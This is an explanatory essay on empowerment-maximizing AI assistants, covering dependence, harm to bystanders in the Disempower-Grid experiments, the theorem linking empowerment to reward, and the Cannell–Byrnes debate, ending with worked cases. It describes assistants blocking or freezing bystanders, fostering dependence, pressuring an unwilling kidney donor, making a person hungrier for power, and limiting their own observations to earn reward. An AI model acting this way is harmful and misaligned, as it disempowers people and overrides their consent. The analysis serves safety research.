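People could also become dependent on the assistant. Suppose it can run everything itself, which gives a person 100 attainable goals while it works and 10 if it fails. Or it can teach them to manage, which gives them 60 goals while it works and 50 if it fails. The reward is $-1/X$, where $X$ is the number of attainable goals, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the assistant assumes it will never fail, running everything scores −1 and teaching scores −1.67, so it runs everything.

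Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume that, at each step, it has a probability above $1 - \gamma$ of permanently stopping work. In this example, assuming a 2% chance per step changes the scores to about −7.0 for running everything and −1.9 for teaching, which gives the assistant a strong reason to teach. The failure rate doesn't have to be realistic, since its purpose is to make the assistant prepare people for its absence.

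They also suggest a harsher version, in which the assistant assumes it may become corrupted and start trying to *reduce* people's power. This should make it avoid holding control that would be dangerous if it were corrupted. It could also give the assistant a reason to leave the destroy button working, since destroying a corrupted assistant would protect people's power.

### Bystanders

An intervention can meet the condition at the start of this section even if it harms somebody else. The earlier case of a housemate who operates the same lamps as the person was a small example. Yang and colleagues use Disempower-Grid (latest version July 2026), their set of grid worlds with boxes, walls and a bystander, to measure how often this happens.

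They define the bystander's disempowerment as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's discounted total of effective empowerment, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The bystander may still be able to move around, but what they do has less effect on where they end up.

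This happens most clearly at bottlenecks. Suppose the bystander can leave a room only through a narrow gap, and the assistant can push a box into it. The bystander can then reach fewer places. If this also gives the person more room or keeps the bystander out of their way, an assistant that maximizes only the person's empowerment has a reason to block the gap.

Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant makes such trades often enough. If the bystander loses at least $\delta_B$ in each trade, and the assistant makes $\eta$ more of them than the reference assistant (after discounting), the extra loss is at least $\eta\,\delta_B$. The bystander ends up worse off if this exceeds everything they gain from the assistant's other behaviour. For example, six extra trades at half a bit each outweigh any gain of less than 3 bits. The theorem mostly adds up gains and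 losses. It can't be used to predict from a floor plan how often an assistant will make these trades; the experiments address that question.

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts on a five-by-five grid for each of four capability levels. The person and the bystander walked to their goals along planned paths and got a new goal whenever they reached one. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximize the person's empowerment and another to infer and serve the person's goal. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

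| What the assistant can do | Maximizing empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The figures range from 27% to 96% overall, but the highest for an assistant that maximized empowerment is 56%. The difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance for the two weaker assistants, but it is statistically significant for the two stronger ones, where the assistant that maximized empowerment did less damage.

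More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. Among those that maximized empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box instead of only those beside it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the person has less need to use one that hurts the bystander. An assistant with no body also can't block anyone's path. Each level of capability had its own set of layouts, so some of the variation could come from the layouts, and the further drop from 31% to 27% is too small to mean much.

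The ability to freeze the bystander had very different effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removed. The other assistant calculated the person's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moved at random, so its estimate already included such movement. This explanation is probably incomplete, because random movement still adds to the leftover uncertainty $H(S \mid A)$ when the bystander might get in the way, so freezing them should raise the person's empowerment at least slightly. In a grid where the person can usually walk around the bystander, that gain may have been too small to matter.

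In the worst layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them harmed the bystander by ending up on the bystander's goal and staying there for the rest of the episode. This happened when it maximized empowerment but not when it inferred the person's goal, because an assistant helping someone reach a particular goal is less likely to settle somewhere by accident. Another assistant built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it until the person came that way.

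In a layout where the bystander started trapped in a corner, the assistant that could move any box left them there. This counts as disempowerment because the reference assistant acts at random, so it would sometimes have moved the box. If the reference assistant did nothing instead, leaving the bystander in the corner would not count as harm. The reported rates therefore mix damage the assistants caused with help they failed to give, and a different reference could change them considerably.

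The empowerment estimates also only approximate the definition, which uses everyone's actual behaviour. In the simulations behind the estimates, all three agents move at random after the first action, so an assistant that would always block the bystander's next move might do more damage than the estimate shows. The rates also reflect how many layouts had a loss, not how large the losses were.

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the person's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before they could reach their goal. An assistant that served only the person had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. Including the bystander significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no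 significant difference in the rest. It also helped the bystander reach more goals, but the person reached fewer.

A plain sum still lets the assistant take all of one person's power if someone else gains enough. If the person goes from 3 bits to 5 while the bystander goes from 1 bit to 0, the sum rises from 4 to 5. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power, with $\xi = 1$, the total falls from 0.68 to −0.04, so the assistant would not make this trade. They prove that no gain to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking someone's last bit, provided that $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. At $\xi = 1$, this guarantee covers gains to only one other person. Extending it to a thousand people would take a $\xi$ of about 10, and the assistant would then give almost no weight to anyone except whoever had the least power.

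## When these behaviours are real help and when they only look like it

An assistant really helps someone if it leaves them better able to get what they want or value than they would have been without it. Empowerment can rise without this happening, as when the assistant unlocks sixteen empty storerooms for a hungry person. Real help can also leave empowerment at zero, as when the assistant brings welcome soup to someone with a fever but would have brought it whatever they ordered. What a person wants can conflict with what they value, as it does for the owner of the locked drinks cabinet, and none of the measures determines which should take priority.

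### What the reward theorem guarantees

The most direct link between empowerment and getting what you want is the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which came up earlier in connection with new routes:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the person's total effective empowerment, $J$ is their average reward (here on a scale from 0 to 1), and $\beta$ is how strongly they favour better actions. Rearranging the theorem gives a lower bound on average reward, $J \geq (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. With $\beta = 2$ and an $\mathcal{E}$ of 0.04 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the bound is 0.27. If the assistant raises $\mathcal{E}$ to 0.16 nats, the bound rises to 0.54.

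The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that goals are spread uniformly, so every way of dividing reward among the states is equally likely. It also assumes that the person is noisily rational, like the one choosing from the menus.

The horizon must also be long enough, so the discount factor must be close enough to 1. Myers and colleagues don't say how close, and they used 0.9 in their experiments.

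Their argument works backwards from the distant future:

1. The person has a goal that an observer doesn't know. Far enough ahead, the person's situation depends on the goal they have been pursuing all along, and hardly at all on what they do right now. So their current action can't reveal more about that distant situation than it reveals about their goal.
2. The action reveals the goal only if some actions serve it better than others. If all actions are equally good, the person chooses at random and the observer learns nothing.
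3. Informative actions are therefore a sign that the person gains something by choosing well. Myers and colleagues conclude that the information is at most $(\beta J/e)^2$, which gives the theorem.

The first step changes what empowerment means. Over the very long horizons that the theorem covers, effective empowerment partly measures how clearly a person's behaviour expresses their goals, because it counts what their actions let you predict, even when the actions don't cause it. For example, when someone reaches for a raincoat, you learn something about their interests and can predict that they will often be outdoors next month, though reaching for the coat today doesn't cause this.

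The first step also works only if the effects of any single action fade. They don't fade in the house with the chute, where going down the chute today determines where the person will be in a year. The theorem is therefore of little use for irreversible choices, where a mistaken assistant could do the most harm.

The published argument for the third step has a gap. Myers and colleagues prove a limit that depends on the full range of possible rewards, from 0 to 1, and then replace that range with the person's average reward, which is smaller. Suppose a person chooses once between two actions. One earns 1, the other earns 0, and an observer has no idea which is which. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better action 73% of the time. Their choice gives the observer 0.11 nats of information about their goal, but the formula with the average reward allows at most 0.07. This example doesn't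 refute the theorem, which is about the long run and not a single choice, but the proof needs a better argument for the replacement.

Even if the theorem is correct, it is about an average, so it doesn't show that a particular person with a particular goal gains. Myers and colleagues suggest that the average could cover an observer's uncertainty about one person, the different skills that person might try out, or a population of people who want different things. If nine people in a group of ten each gain 0.1 and the tenth loses 0.5, the average still goes up.

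Raising the floor also doesn't necessarily raise the reward. In the example above, the person's average reward could have been 0.8 when the floor was 0.27, and fallen to 0.6 as the assistant raised the floor to 0.54. For the same $\mathcal{E}$, the floor is lower for people who choose more reliably, because their actions are informative even when little depends on them. At $\beta = 4$, an $\mathcal{E}$ of 0.16 guarantees an average reward of only 0.27.

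Of the assumptions, real people most obviously break the one that goals are uniformly distributed. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions if it includes a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to want. To calculate this term, an assistant would need to know something about people's goals, which the method is designed to avoid.

### Three rides to the wrong town

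Information about goals can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. A person wants to get home tonight, but the only bus there turns up half the time. The assistant has time to do one thing. Action X arranges guaranteed rides to three other towns, where the person doesn't want to go. Action Y arranges a guaranteed ride home.

Take goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 2$, treat each of the four destinations as a possible goal, and ignore delay. The sums inside the logarithm are

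$$X:\; 0.5^2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.25 \qquad\qquad Y:\; 1$$

This is 1.70 bits for X and 0 bits for Y. The assistant chooses X, and the person still has a 50% chance of spending the night at the bus stop.

The result follows from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call neutrality. Under this axiom, a person's power depends on how many goals they can attain and how reliably, but never on which goals these are. Suppose the assistant instead gives a weight of $w$ to getting home and divides the remaining $1-w$ equally among the other towns. Then Y scores higher if

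$$w > 0.25\,w + (1 - w)$$

which means that $w$ must be above 4/7, or about 57%. The number of other towns no longer matters, because they share the same $1-w$ however many there are. With equal weights, each new town adds another 1 to the score of X.

Let $w$ be the assistant's estimate of the chance that the person wants to go home. The chance that they get where they want to go is $0.5w + (1-w)$ with X and $w$ with Y, so Y is better only when $w$ is above 2/3. When $w$ is between 57% and 67%, the weighted measure favours Y although X is more likely to succeed, because $\zeta = 2$ gives a 50% chance of getting home only a quarter of the credit of a certainty. So adding correct beliefs about goals brings the measure closer to what the person wants, but it can still favour the action that is less likely to succeed.

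Incorrect beliefs are a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that people at this bus stop want to go home, but only 60% of them do. It always chooses Y, which satisfies 60% of them, when X would have satisfied 70%. Equal weights protect people against this kind of overconfidence, which is the best argument for leaving goals out.

### Ways to combine empowerment with beliefs about goals

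Researchers have suggested several hybrids, which differ in where the information about goals comes in.

The weighted sum is the most flexible. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is still that an assistant with no information about anyone's goals can be useful as well as safe. But they also expect designers to use large language models, which contain a lot of general information about what people tend to want, to help list the possible goals. The same information could supply the weights, without data about any individual. This would probably be enough at the bus stop, since most people waiting there late at night want to go home. It would work worse for someone with unusual goals.

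Du and colleagues' copilot used a fixed mixture of task reward and empowerment, and it hovered when the empowerment bonus was too large. No single weight suits the whole flight, because the pilot needs room to manoeuvre while looking for the landing site and needs to descend after finding it.

An assistant could also switch between methods. Du and colleagues suggested this for the block grid, where goal inference could get stuck. Zhao considered a version in which a separate module detects when a person has committed to something, and the assistant then stops preserving options and helps them finish. He thought this would have many problems of its own. Detecting commitment is itself a judgement about what the person wants.

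Effective empowerment depends on how the person really behaves, so it already contains some information about their goals. Myers and colleagues argue that it therefore helps people reach the states they want instead of all possible states. The bus stop example shows that this is only half true. If the person never takes rides to other towns, X correctly adds nothing to their effective empowerment. But if they always try to go home, an observer can predict their action perfectly, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits with either the unreliable bus or the guaranteed ride, even though the ride makes getting home certain.

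In many cases the assistant could just ask the person. If they answer truthfully and the question takes one step, with a discount factor of 0.9, asking first is worth 0.9 whatever they want. Without asking, the assistant can get at most 0.67 at $w = 2/3$. When a question would interrupt something important, or the person doesn't know the answer, the assistant has to rely on its estimate.

### Whether the remainder matters

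In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that examples like the bus stop leave out the long run, which matters most. Someone who hopes to build a cathedral and someone who hopes to explore the oceans both need health, knowledge, money and allies for decades, so an assistant can help either without knowing which goal that person has. Cannell expects good plans for almost any reasonable set of values to converge in this way as the planning horizon grows, and he describes empowerment as an estimate of the path they converge on.

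This is also Cannell's answer to the worry that any simple measure goes wrong when a powerful system optimizes it too hard. A typical proxy for human values is a guess at the goal, so a system that optimizes it also pursues the errors in the guess. He thinks empowerment is different because it is an estimate of what different goals have in common. People's values also change, and he thinks the ones that differ most from empowerment are the least stable. An AI system that locked in today's version of those values could do lasting damage, whereas one that kept people powerful would leave them able to pursue whatever they valued later.

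Cannell supports this with an argument from evolution. A person typically reproduces after around 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, at 100 cycles a second for 32 years. He argues that no brain could plan directly for something so far off, so evolution produced brains that mostly pursue empowerment, with curiosity, status and even fun as means to it. On this view, an assistant that maximizes empowerment serves most of what people care about, apart from short-term satisfactions, which he leaves to a learned model of their values.

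Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, answered in the comments by separating three claims: that advanced AI systems will have a robust concept of empowerment, that training can make them want to maximize humanity's, and that it would be good if they did. He doubted all three. On the first, he had no idea how someone could spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. His own concept of empowerment came from everyday examples and didn't extend to strange cases, and he expected an AI system's concept to have the same limits. He suggested that researchers work out a formula themselves and train the system on many worked examples. Cannell replied that he had never meant the system to pick up the concept by itself, because in his proposal empowerment is the objective from the start.

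They disagree most about real help on the third claim. Byrnes accepts that values may drift, but he argues that the values Cannell is willing to leave out determine what the future is like. It could hold a varied society of flourishing people, only matter arranged to feel pleasure, or only paperclips. A civilization heading for any of these would gather resources and knowledge first. People care which one they end up with, and whether their values change through their own reflection or because something rewrote them.

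Byrnes also rejects the step from evolution to what people want. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), he agrees that many human drives work as rough approximations to an empowerment drive. A fear of heights, for example, preserves people's options by stopping them from falling to their deaths. But evolution gave people the fear itself, along with appetites, affection and a dislike of pain. An infant can't calculate which actions will leave it with more options. A quick-tempered person may gain power because others avoid crossing them, without ever having thought about gaining it. Approximations also tend to become less accurate in new surroundings, so a drive that once increased people's options may not do so in a world with advanced AI.

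In responses that Byrnes printed alongside his text, Cannell disputes the point about infants. He thinks the search for information and options is among the main signals that drive an infant's learning, and that children learn to seek status because other people's beliefs are part of what they need to control. The psychological question is open, but Byrnes's objection doesn't depend on the answer. Even if a love of music began as a way to gain allies, someone who now loves music for itself would lose something if an assistant replaced the music with a more efficient way to gain allies.

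Cannell and Byrnes could both be right, because they are counting different things. Two couples might save in the same way for 30 years, one to buy a farm and the other to endow a library. Empowerment accounts for nearly every step in their plans, but not for what they want the money for. An assistant that supported the saving and then opposed the spending would have helped neither couple.

Matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's, as Cannell suggests, doesn't solve the problem. A good meal eaten alone uses up money that would have given the person options later, and gives them none in return. A steeper discount makes the lost options count for less, so the assistant objects less, but it never counts the meal as a gain. At best, the assistant is indifferent, if its horizon is too short to include anything else the money could have bought.

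Byrnes also asked how the formula could distinguish between two plans. In one, the assistant gathers resources on Monday and gives them to the person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday making the person hungrier for power, and they gather the resources themselves. Cannell replied that an AI system more capable than people would find it easier to create the wealth directly. That is a good answer about earning, but the assistant could create the wealth and also make the person hungrier for power. Suppose the resources give a person 3 bits of empowerment, and they soon spend enough to permanently lower this to 2.5 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, their discounted total is about 25 bits. If the assistant first persuades them never to spend anything, the total is 30 bits.

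Whether these behaviours are real help depends partly on how empowerment is measured. In the basic version of Heitzig and Potham's measure, the assistant models how a person would pursue each possible goal, but not which goal the person actually has. It therefore has no incentive to change that goal, or to prevent it from changing as a side effect of something else, so the measure doesn't protect the person's values.

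Cannell cites experiments in which simple forms of empowerment soon led to useful behaviour. The experiments took place in small simulated worlds whose designers had already decided what counted as success. They support the idea that different goals share many early steps, but they can't show what an assistant would do when people tried to use what they had gained.

### Five questions to ask about an intervention

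Someone who has to decide whether an assistant should act this way can check for these failures one at a time.

1. Does the state description contain what the person cares about? At the bus stop, suppose the designer lists the five rooms of the person's home as separate goals. X then scores 5 × 0.25 + 3 = 4.25 and Y scores 5, so the assistant chooses the ride home, although nothing in the world has changed. A description can also leave things out, such as pain or privacy. Myers and colleagues warn that if an assistant can limit what it observes, it may find ways to earn reward without helping.
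2. Are the person's goals open or settled? If they could want many things, extra options are likely to include some that they will use. Once they have decided, the assistant should help them do it.
3. Can the person find and use the new options in practice?
4. Does the horizon fit? It should be long enough for the benefit to show up, but a long horizon also makes the assistant more willing to impose costs now for the sake of options later.
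5. Who pays? An assistant can empower one person by blocking a bystander. Myers and colleagues also point out that someone could reverse the sign of the objective and use it to handicap political opponents.

No formula combines the answers to these questions, and a single bad answer can make an intervention annoying or harmful. The three cases below are invented, and each goes wrong on a different question.

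A woman who uses a walking frame has boxes piled in her hallway, and a household robot could move them. She can get to two rooms now and could get to five with the hallway clear, so her channel capacity would rise from 1 bit to 2.32 bits.

She goes to different rooms at different times of day, so she has no single fixed goal. She already knows the rooms and can reach them if the gap is wide enough for her walking frame. The robot has to check the width, because a gap too narrow for the frame could still raise her empowerment score in a model that left the frame out, without helping her. A horizon of a few minutes is long enough to cover the walk. Putting the boxes in her own spare cupboard doesn't get in anyone else's way, but stacking them outside a neighbour's door would.

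The weak point is the robot's state description. If it contains only positions, the robot can't distinguish boxes left by a delivery driver from boxes that the person it is helping has put in order for a move on Friday. If the robot mixed those up, she would lose an afternoon. Raising her empowerment is still very likely to be real help here, and asking her one question first removes most of the remaining risk.

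A man wants to donate a kidney to his sister, and the assistant can make the arrangements. Donating would permanently close off some of his options, as having a child would, so an assistant that maximizes his channel capacity would favor not donating.

Weights on goals can change this. Suppose he has 100 other goals, each one step away, and the operation takes one step and rules out five of them. His sister's recovery has a weight of $w$, and the other goals share the rest equally. With $\zeta = 2$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the operation raises his power if $w$ is above about 18%. With a discount factor of 0.99, $w$ must be above about 71%. The more patient assistant needs to be surer of this goal because he could still donate tomorrow, which seems nearly as good as donating today. But his sister may not be able to wait, and delay will seem almost harmless if the model leaves out her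 declining health.

It also matters whose power the objective includes. Suppose the operation reduces the donor's attainable goals from 100 to 95 and increases the recipient's from 10 to 50. With $\xi = 1$, Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives 3.18 bits before the operation and 5.03 bits after. An assistant with this objective would support the donation without knowing anything about the donor's goals.

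That result looks like help, but the calculation would be the same if he had refused. It doesn't include his consent, so the objective gives the assistant as much reason to pressure an unwilling brother as to assist a willing one. Wider effects might count against this, since people who feared such pressure could lose power in other ways, but he would then be protected only if the assistant predicted those effects. Real help here means carrying out a decision he has made and confirmed, so the assistant needs to know about the decision itself.

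**A steadier pointer.** A person with a hand tremor uses a computer, and the assistant can filter their mouse movements. Suppose their intended movements have a variance of 9 and the tremor adds a variance of 4. The formula used earlier for the drone in the wind gives them 0.85 bits of empowerment. The filter reduces the tremor's variance to 1, but it also damps the intended movements, reducing their variance to 4. The person now has 1.16 bits, even though the pointer travels less far. An assistant using the variance proxy would reject this filter, because the total variance drops from 13 to 5.

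For clicking on icons, the filter is real help. The person may want to click on anything, so their goals are open, and they can use the improvement immediately. It takes nothing from anyone else. The choice of horizon matters because filters add a slight delay. An assistant that measured the person's influence over only the first tenth of a second might conclude that the filter made things worse, as Reddy and colleagues found when they measured a pilot's influence over only the next moment.

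The filter may stop helping if the same person opens a drawing program, because they now want long, fast strokes and the filter shortens them. The score is still 1.16 bits, because the formula depends only on the ratio of intended movement to tremor. The assistant could try to infer from the open program that the person's goal has changed, but it is simpler to let them set the filter's strength and leave it where they set it.
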